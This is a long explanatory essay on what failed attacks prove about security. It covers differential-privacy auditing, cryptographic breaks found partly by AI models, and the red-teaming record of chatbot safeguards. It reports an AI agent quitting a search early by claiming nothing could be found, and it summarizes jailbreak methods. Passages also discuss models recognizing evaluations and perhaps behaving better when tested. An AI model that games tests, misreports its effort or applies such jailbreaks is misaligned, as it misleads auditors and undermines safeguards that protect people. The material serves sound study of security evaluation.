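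The way the auditor measures leakage matters too. Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, estimated the Rényi divergence directly, using a neural network to search for the best scoring function. They trained 500 models with a blank image as the canary and 500 without it, and used only each final model's loss on that image. They also chose starting weights that made training unusually sensitive to the canary. Here are some of their results beside those of the best earlier method of this kind:

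| Images | Rényi order | Proved limit | Earlier method | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| MNIST | 2 | 10 | 5.32 | 2.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 6.61 | 2.75 |

The new method closes most of the gap in the upper two rows but does much worse in the lower two, where the divergence depends heavily on rare outputs that 500 runs may not contain. Its values are better read as estimates than as firm lower limits, because the simplest confidence bound in the paper would subtract 3.0 at order 2 and 12.0 at order 1.25, more than any of the method's estimates in these comparisons.

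A loose proof can come from a programming mistake. The library SmartNoise SQL adds up the privacy loss from successive queries, but a missing logarithm in one formula made the reported total higher than necessary, so users had more privacy than the total indicated.

### Hidden training steps

The most hopeful explanation for a gap is that attackers usually see only the finished model, and the noise from later training steps may hide a record's influence on earlier ones. This is known as privacy amplification by iteration.

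Take a model with a single weight. Each training step multiplies the weight by 0.9, adds 0.1 if the canary is present, and adds noise with standard deviation 1. An attacker who sees every step collects a little more evidence each time, so the separation $\mu$ is $0.1\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. At 100 steps, $\mu$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is about 4.4 (again at $\delta = 10^{-5}$). At 10,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ is above 90. If she sees only the final weight, the separation never exceeds

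$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.9}{1 - 0.9}} \approx 0.44,$$

and $\varepsilon$ stays at about 1.7 however long the training lasts.

The argument works because each step shrinks earlier differences between two models. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the usual condition. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, a small enough gradient step never moves the models further apart, and if the loss is also strongly convex, the step brings them closer.

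Neural networks don't have convex losses, so a training step can also enlarge the difference a canary makes. Suppose each step doubles the weight instead of shrinking it, and training uses the canary only in the first step. The doubling enlarges the canary's effect along with the early noise, and the later noise is small by comparison. After the remaining 99 steps, the canary is still 87% as visible as it was after the first. If each step left the weight's size unchanged, the canary would end up only a tenth as visible as it was after the first step.

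According to Xiang and colleagues, an audit with specially designed canaries showed that hiding the intermediate steps of DP-SGD doesn't improve its guarantee. Theorists have published results on both sides. Judging by their titles, one paper cited in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) reports "no privacy amplification" for non-convex losses, and another reports a convergent privacy loss "without convexity and smoothness". These results can both be true, because a guarantee can fail for the worst possible loss function and still hold under extra conditions.

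A developer who wants to claim the extra privacy therefore has to prove that her own training meets such conditions. A low audit result for the final model isn't enough, since a weak canary could also produce one. The evidence against extra privacy needs care too, because one of the two audits with badly chosen cutoffs tested this same setting, where the attacker saw only the starting weights and the final model.

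### A verifier is also an attacker

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved that any privacy guarantee outsiders can verify efficiently can also be broken efficiently. So if a better test could efficiently confirm the contractor's claim, rather than just fail to refute it, the guarantee could also be broken efficiently.

The verifier runs the algorithm on databases she chooses. At least two-thirds of the time, she must accept an algorithm that is private and reject one that misses the guarantee by more than a margin $\alpha$. If she needs $r$ outputs from each database, then for every algorithm that misses by more than $\alpha$, there are two neighboring databases that an attacker can tell apart using $r$ outputs.

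The proof uses the verifier to build an attack. Let $D$ and $D'$ be the neighboring databases on which the algorithm violates the guarantee most. The attacker has $r$ outputs from one of them and wants to know which. She generates $r$ more outputs from $D$ and gives both batches to the verifier, as if they came from an algorithm run on two different databases. If the original outputs came from $D$, the batches have the same distribution, as they would under perfect privacy, so the verifier will probably accept. If they came from $D'$, the verifier will probably reject.

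A verifier can be used as an attack only on algorithms that fail the guarantee. But if the guarantee is strong, an algorithm that narrowly misses it should still hide a person's record from someone who sees many outputs, so the verifier needs at least that many outputs to detect the failure.

For a trained model, the theorem is less alarming for patients than for the auditor. An attacker usually gets one published model, and verifying the training program by running it thousands of times on invented data doesn't give her any more. The difficulty is the number of runs. Gilbert and McMillan's bounds, without constants, are as follows, where $n$ is the number of possible outputs and $\beta$ is the probability of the least likely output on any database:

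| What the verifier has | Guarantee with $\delta = 0$ | Guarantee with $\delta > 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | No finite number of runs is enough | At least about $n$ and at least $1/\alpha^2$; $n/\alpha^2$ is enough |
| Outputs and an untrusted description of the algorithm | At least $1/(\beta\alpha^2)$; $\ln n/(\alpha^2\beta^2)$ is enough | $\sqrt{n}/\alpha^2$ is enough |

When $\delta = 0$, the guarantee applies to every output, including ones so rare that nobody will see them. An algorithm might print a particular word once in $10^{13}$ runs on one database and once in $10^{26}$ runs on a neighboring database. That word would almost certainly reveal which database was used, but a verifier who runs the algorithm a billion times will probably never see it. If she can run it more times, the designer can make the word rarer.

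Allowing a positive $\delta$ lets the verifier ignore such events, but $\delta$ is normally tiny, and Gilbert and McMillan use $10^{-8}$ as a typical value. Checking it to within a margin of that size takes on the order of $10^{16}$ runs, or about 300 years at a million runs per second. To reduce the number of runs, she can accept a much larger $\delta$, or the company can describe its algorithm in advance. The description helps even if she doesn't trust it, because checking a stated distribution takes fewer samples than estimating an unknown one.

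### An algorithm that passes every test

A more recent result rules out reliable testing even when the violation is huge. In *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, Shi and Ma (2025) considered an auditor who sees $n$ outputs of an algorithm on each of two neighboring datasets. The auditor can wrongly accuse a private algorithm or wrongly pass one that isn't private. They proved that the worst-case rates of these two errors must add up to at least 1. If the auditor accuses private algorithms at most 5% of the time, some algorithm with almost no privacy will pass at least 95% of the time.

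The proof describes how to build that algorithm. The algorithm prints a random number between 0 and 1 when run on the dataset without the canary. For the dataset with the canary, the designer divides that range into $m^2$ equal intervals, secretly picks $m$ of them at random, and has the algorithm print a random number from those alone. If $m$ is a billion and the auditor collects 1,000 outputs from each dataset, the outputs from the second dataset look exactly like ordinary random numbers unless two of them fall in the same interval, which happens in about one audit in 2,000.

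Someone with the list of chosen intervals can identify the dataset from a single output. If the dataset contains the canary, the output always falls in a listed interval, and if it doesn't, the chance of that is one in a billion. The list works like the key in the hospital's model, but this result doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute. The auditor's outputs don't contain enough information, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help her.

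Shi and Ma show that an extra assumption makes testing possible again. If larger outputs are always stronger evidence for the same dataset, the auditor can control both errors, as long as she leaves a gap between the guarantee she tests and the violations she wants to catch. Normal noise with a fixed spread meets this condition, unlike the secret intervals. But she can't confirm the assumption from the outputs, because those from the secret intervals look no more suspicious. Even if the assumption holds, she has tested only one pair of datasets, and the guarantee covers all pairs.

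*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) similarly concludes that, without assumptions, no method that sees only outputs can guarantee any level of precision in estimating $\varepsilon$. If there is a known limit on how sharply the output densities change, a simple histogram is enough, but a dishonest provider could lie about that limit too. If the estimate contradicts the provider's claims, at least one claim is false. If it agrees, the provider may be honest or may have misled the tester.

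### Reading the code

An auditor who can read the program can check its code as well as its outputs. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, recommend proving that a mathematical model of the system is private, then using code review and tests to check that the program matches the model. They stress that passing the tests can raise confidence but can't replace the proof. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is differentially private, so someone has to prove that the particular program is private or build it from parts already proven private.

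*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding mismatches between a program and its privacy proof. A private program should use personal data only inside a few functions that add noise. The tool runs the program on one dataset and records the inputs and outputs of each of these functions. It then runs the program on a neighboring dataset with the same random numbers, but makes each noise function return its recorded output. Nothing outside those functions should change, so if the program takes a different path, private data has leaked into the code outside them.

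The tool also compares the inputs to each noise function in the two runs. Suppose a program counts patients, doubles the count, and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. Adding one patient changes the doubled count by 2, which shows that the noise is too small. The tool can find this mistake in two runs, whereas an outside auditor might need thousands.

Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations, including these:

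| Library | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Removes extreme values, then computes with the original data anyway | One outlier can change the result by any amount |
| Synthcity | A formula for the amount of noise can come to zero | The program releases the true value |
| Diffprivlib | Sets some of the noise using only the lower end of a variable's range | A variable running from 0 to 100 may get no noise there |
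| MOSTLY AI | Runs two noisy computations on a column but counts the cost of one | The true cost can be $2\varepsilon$ when the program reports $\varepsilon$ |
| Opacus | Uses the exact number of records in training | The result can depend on a number that should be private |

None of these faults is in the mathematics of differential privacy. The original research code for another library, Private-PGM, set the noise correctly, and the error seems to have appeared when developers moved the code to a new package. An outside auditor could easily miss the SmartNoise fault, because it does serious harm only if the data contains an extreme value. The tool found no violations in the parts of Google's library, Jax Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP and OpenDP that Cebere and colleagues tested.

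Those clean results are also null results, because the tool checks only the pairs of datasets and program paths that someone thought to test. It can miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. Developers have to mark by hand which values shouldn't depend on private data. The tool is designed to catch honest mistakes, not code written to evade it.

Cebere and colleagues recommend that developers use systems such as OpenDP or Tumult Analytics where they can. These systems restrict programmers to combining approved operations and calculate the necessary noise automatically, so the privacy guarantee holds for every dataset if the approved operations are correct. Many companies would have to rewrite large parts of their existing software to use these systems.

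The hospital would also have to know that the contractor trained its model with the code she showed the auditor. The cryptographic proof of training described earlier can establish this, but the proof will still be valid if the agreed procedure sets the noise too low.

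## What happened when stronger attackers arrived

A hospital that can't get a proof can still ask how long attacks usually keep failing before one succeeds. Cryptographers have the best record of this because they publish their designs in full, invite everyone to attack them, and leave them unchanged for years.

### SIKE and HAWK

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks even by quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in 2017 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was choosing replacements for the encryption that large quantum computers would break. The basic idea had been public since 2011, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version. In early July 2022, after three rounds of review, NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack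 that recovered a key for the smallest full-size version in about an hour on one processor core.

The attack needed only ordinary resources and used a theorem published in 1997. For eleven years, the reviewers had enough computing power to break the scheme but didn't know how.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, lost much of its security but not all of it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Leiden researchers helped design the scheme. Its designers entered it in a later NIST competition, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography then set the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to work on HAWK. After about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of model usage,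 they had an attack that cut the effective key size in half. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

The larger versions are still impractical to attack. But users would need keys twice as long to get the promised security, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

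The 60 hours of AI work and the two years of human work aren't comparable. The 60 hours are the running time of several AI agents working in parallel, while the two years are the length of a competition in which reviewers had dozens of other schemes to examine. Nobody recorded how many hours experts spent on HAWK, and it may have been less than one person's working year. qtonicquantum also reports that another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to produce a separate, weaker attack, in a draft dated eleven days before Anthropic's announcement.

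### Following a whole group of schemes

SIKE and HAWK are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often schemes fail. Measuring that requires a group of schemes chosen before anyone knows which will be broken. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein did this in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), using the 69 submissions that NIST accepted into its first post-quantum competition in 2017. He counted a submission as a failure if known attacks put its smallest version below the minimum security NIST had asked for.

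| Group | Submissions | Failed by late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 48% |
| Not broken by the end of round 1 | 48 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 36% |

The middle row comes closest in this field to a measured answer to the hospital's question. These schemes had survived a little over a year of public attack, and many of the attackers had good reason to break them because they had entered rival schemes. A quarter of the schemes failed within the next five years. The designs NIST chose as most promising did no better.

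These were new designs. Among older designs, more of the weak ones have probably been broken already. The 25% is a minimum, because some of the surviving 36 may have flaws nobody has found. A hospital that took a year of failed attacks as proof of security would therefore have been wrong at least a quarter of the time.

### Attacks that stop short of the full cipher

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) has held for much longer. NIST adopted it in 2001, and few algorithms have attracted more attempts to break them. AES scrambles data by repeating the same operation, called a round, ten times in its 128-bit version. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview do the same with several ciphers:

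| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | Needs $2^{105}$ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster, but still impractical |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | $2^{98}$ message pairs and $2^{86}$ work | Fewer than $2^{30}$ messages and at most a few hours on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | More than $2^{70}$ message pairs and $2^{90}$ decryptions | Practical |

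The messages for the AES attack would fill about $6 \times 10^{32}$ bytes, so nobody will carry it out. The LEA result is more worrying because a single advance made an attack on thirteen rounds, previously far out of reach, possible in an afternoon. The full cipher has eleven more rounds, but nothing in the earlier research suggested that such a large advance was coming. Anthropic says it needs to do more work to understand the LEA result fully.

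In its first runs on AES, Claude reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", and it described AES as the most-studied block cipher in existence. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on this kind of problem and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas. After a few more days of work and a handful of short messages, it found the improved attack with the same knowledge and capacity it had at the start. Similarly, with HAWK, one AI agent rejected the decisive idea as infeasible and a second agent made it work.

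An auditor who uses AI agents as attackers should therefore read the transcripts of failed runs, since in some of them the agent may have stopped searching because it expected to find nothing.

Successful attacks need checking too. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see it recover a key, but two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the AES attack, which nobody can run, was correct. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green judges the two results very different in quality.

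### RSA's slow decline

Past failures to factor the large numbers used in RSA have predicted later failures quite well. RSA is secure only if nobody can factor these numbers, each the product of two secret primes. RSA's developers published a list of such numbers as challenges to track progress. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number from the list. The computation ran on tens of thousands of machines and would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

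That record stood for more than six years and was then broken twice in 16 days. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, which *New RSA number factored* rates as about as hard as finding a 74-bit key. On September 19, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had factored an 896-bit number with Claude. In both cases, AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and the work used idle machines.

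This looks sudden, but it fits the old forecasts. The standard estimate for the time needed to factor $N$ with the best published algorithm is proportional to

$$e^{\,1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}}.$$

If we scale this to match the 2020 computation, it gives the following costs on the processors of that time:

| Size in bits | Estimated core-years |
|---|---|
| 829 | 2,700 (measured) |
| 862 | 7,000 |
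| 896 | 18,000 |
| 1,024 | 540,000 |
| 2,048 | $6 \times 10^{14}$ |

The 896-bit number was only about seven times as hard to factor as the one from 2020, and a company with a large fleet of graphics processors can supply the extra computing power. The agents made existing methods cheaper to run without a better algorithm. Ivezic reports Weis's view that many organizations with such fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys, which is plausible because those keys are about 30 times as hard to break as the 896-bit number. The 2,048-bit keys in common use are about 35 billion times as hard, so ordinary computers running known algorithms still cannot break them.

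Forecasts like this are possible because the algorithm has hardly changed since the 1990s and researchers know how the computation it requires grows. The forecasts would fail immediately if someone found a much better algorithm. For chatbots, there is no comparable formula for the computation required by the best known attack, let alone one that has held for thirty years.

### A hypothesis that fell after 27 years

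In October 2026 an AI system overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which theorists had built a large body of work. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of $n$ yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of constraints with three variables each. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps, and better methods had reduced this to $2^{cn}$ for smaller and smaller values of $c$. The hypothesis held that $c$ could not be made arbitrarily close to zero.

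OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, with a machine-checked proof. Its algorithm takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and dated its model's discovery of the core algorithm to October 16. Researchers found simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). As with SIKE, people could have followed the argument years before anyone produced it.

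The refutation removes support from other results. In 2015, for example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that computing the fewest single-letter edits needed to turn one text into another takes at least roughly quadratic time, unless a stronger version of the hypothesis is false. That version is now known to be false too, so their theorem, though still correct, no longer gives any reason to believe that a faster algorithm can't exist. The theorem doesn't provide a faster algorithm either.

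Similarly, if a security proof depends on an assumption that turns out to be false, the system may still be safe, but the only evidence for that is again that attacks on it have failed.

The new algorithm still isn't fast enough to settle whether P equals NP, and it doesn't break any encryption by itself. But within weeks, by the end of November, researchers had used it to build slightly faster attacks on some of the mathematical problems behind the new post-quantum standards, according to a footnote in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

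### The announcement of December 5, 2026

The most serious disclosure came from Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), who said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The disclosure was also the least detailed. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up the deadline for completing their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

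US officials had taken a similar position three days earlier, saying they saw no immediate threat, while researchers expected the attacks to improve (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Outsiders can't yet judge how large the weaknesses are, but two companies found them independently, and both are spending money on the assumption that they matter. Cryptography in wide use has usually survived decades of attack. That is the strongest kind of null result anybody has, and here it failed to rule out weaknesses. The same statement defends testing by saying that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Cryptographers do work this way, but in this case the trust was partly misplaced.

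### Are the new standards safe?

According to the statement, the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards because those use different mathematics. That difference is good evidence that these weaknesses don't carry over, but it doesn't establish that the standards have no weaknesses of their own. Anthropic had published a result on that question five days earlier.

The main standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. To save time and space, they use lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure and runs in quasi-polynomial time, far less than the exponential time people had thought necessary for large lattices of this kind.

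Ryan (2026) says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography, because it requires too many operations to begin with. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a recently formed body of academic cryptographers, estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. By that estimate, the new attack requires vastly more operations than the old ones.

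An attack can be a breakthrough and still be useless. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes $2^{n/2}$ steps on a lattice of size $n$, and the new one takes $2^{16(\log_2 n)^2}$.

| Size $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{1024}$ |
| 1,024 | $2^{512}$ | $2^{1600}$ |
| 8,192 | $2^{4096}$ | $2^{2704}$ |

The new attack is faster only at sizes where both attacks are infeasible. But if someone reduced the 16 to 1, it would take $2^{64}$ steps at $n = 256$, and anyone with a suitable quantum computer could break the scheme. The review group thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, and says the key question is whether they will make the real standards easier to attack.

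Bernstein (2025) had already argued, in a message to an internet standards group, that ordinary attacks had improved by more than 10 bits, a factor of over a thousand, and that NIST should withdraw its claim that ML-KEM is as hard to break as AES. He compared dismissing these advances because nobody can yet demonstrate a break to dismissing quantum computers for the same reason. Nobody has broken ML-KEM in practice, but its security margin has been shrinking.

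Cryptographers also found a null result from the same episode encouraging. Anthropic said that it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. The review group called this meaningful evidence for the security of the unstructured schemes. The reasoning is sound because the same models had just made a major discovery about a closely related problem, which served as a rough positive control by showing that the search could find something. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how much effort went into each target. The group asks AI laboratories to publish this information, along with what they tried and which systems they failed to break.

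It also recommends combining two schemes that use different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme. This is sensible advice for anyone who has to rely on null results.

### A chatbot safeguard meets the public

The record for AI safeguards is only a few years long. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented case. They are separate models that screen what users send to a chatbot and what it sends back. They are trained on examples that another model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

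*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first long test. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, with a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, which was the requirement for counting as universal.

That prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be useful. Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels to pass. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one.

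People who took the first test as a sign that universal jailbreaks didn't exist were wrong, but the later results were consistent with the statistical limit it implied. If each hour is treated as an independent attempt, which is a generous assumption, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak give a 95% upper limit of about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 3,700 further hours would produce between three and four. The one or two found were well within that limit, even though the safeguard had changed between the tests.

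Anthropic's next generation, which Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses much less computing power and refuses fewer harmless requests. About 1,700 hours of red-teaming found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The public bounty for Claude Fable 5 followed in June 2026. Here are all four exercises with the same calculation:

| Exercise | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest plausible rate (95%) |
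|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge, 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
| Successor, 2026 | 1,700 | 0 | 1 per 570 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 per 330 hours |

The last two rows show no universal jailbreaks, but they rule out less than the first two because testers spent fewer hours. If the true rate in the public challenge was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, an equally strong safeguard would have a 48% chance of getting through the 2,700 hours of the two later exercises without one. The newer safeguards may well be stronger, but these results aren't enough to establish that.

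### Ten minutes, then seven hours

Government testers have better evidence of improvement because they usually keep going until they break the system and can then report how long it took. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

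Seven hours is one working day for an expert, whereas the bounties took thousands of hours and produced one success or none. These figures don't contradict each other, because the systems and rules were different, but they are a reason not to treat an hour as a standard unit of effort. A day's work by a few people who break safeguards for a living may achieve more than months of attempts by a crowd, so a developer who reports only the total hours leaves out the most important information, which is how skilled the attackers were.

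*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers at the institute and elsewhere, presents the first fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The method also succeeded against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Earlier automated attacks had failed on such systems.

The method triggers many warnings while searching for a jailbreak, so a developer who looks for patterns across a whole account, not only within single conversations, has a good chance of noticing. The finished jailbreak is harder to stop, and the person using it may not be the one who ran the search.

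*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test on twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. Attacks designed for each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The twelve weren't a random sample, so this isn't a failure rate for defenses in general. It does suggest that a low attack success rate in the paper introducing a defense is weak evidence of security, since the designers have usually run attacks that other people built for other targets.

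### Success against effort and skill

A curve of success against effort can warn an auditor before anything breaks completely. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how often a simple randomized attack succeeded as the number of attempts $N$ grew to 10,000. Their fitted curve was a power law,

$$-\ln(\text{success rate}) = a N^{-b}.$$

Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of the test requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Fitting the curve to those two points gives $b$ of about 0.28 and $a$ of about 3.2. The fitted curve gives a success rate of 4% for a single attempt and 93% for a million. The 93% figure is an extrapolation to 100 times the largest number of attempts measured and, like the Beta-curve forecasts, assumes that the attack eventually succeeds on every request.

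Attackers can be stronger in capability as well as effort. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 500 pairings. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and fitted S-shaped curves relating the attack success rate to the capability gap between attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

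If the pattern holds, new models should be harder to break for an attacker of fixed ability, but a model left in service for three years gets easier to break because attackers' models keep improving. An old attacker's failure to break a new model can therefore stop being evidence of security even if the model doesn't change.

The curves cover the attack procedures and models of 2025, and an exam score is a crude measure of skill at manipulation. The curves also describe gradual change, so they wouldn't have predicted a break like SIKE's, where the relevant difference between attackers was a single idea.

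### Unbroken, or just unattacked?

A scheme counts as unbroken whether experts attacked it for twenty years or nobody looked at it. Anthropic thinks many ciphers in use have received less scrutiny than they deserve, and expects AI models to find some of their flaws. If that is right, the number of breaks will rise for a while, even among old designs, partly because nobody had tested them properly.

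Publicity biases the record the other way, because a researcher who breaks a famous scheme gets a paper and headlines, while one who fails for six months usually publishes nothing. The record therefore overstates how often attacks succeed and omits most of the evidence for the schemes that survived. Bernstein's count avoids the overstatement because it starts from a complete list. Nobody has done the same for AI safeguards, for instance by listing every model released in one year and recording which ones testers had broken by the next.

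AI safeguards also change over time. HAWK's designers could not repair it without giving up its advantages, whereas a developer who learns of a jailbreak can often retrain a classifier within days. A single break is therefore less damaging, but a null result is also less durable, since the next update may reopen an old hole. Any change made to reduce unnecessary refusals may also weaken the defense, as the move from Anthropic's prototype to its public version probably did. An auditor should at least record which version she tested and repeat a fixed set of attacks after every change.

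Unlike a cipher, a language model might behave better during a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. Recognizing a test doesn't mean that a model acts differently in one, but an auditor can no longer assume that it can't.

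Suppose a model recognizes 80% of the prompts in a 520-prompt test and behaves safely on those only because it recognizes them. Only the other 104 prompts are then informative, so after a run with no harmful responses, the upper limit on the harm rate in real use is about 2.8% instead of 0.57%. The auditor can't make this correction because she doesn't know what share of the prompts the model recognizes.

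The conditions of a test can also make a system look weaker than it is. Developers normally ban accounts that trigger many warnings, but they may exempt official testers so that they can finish their work. An attack that takes thousands of flagged messages would then succeed in the test but might fail outside it, unless the attacker has many fresh accounts.
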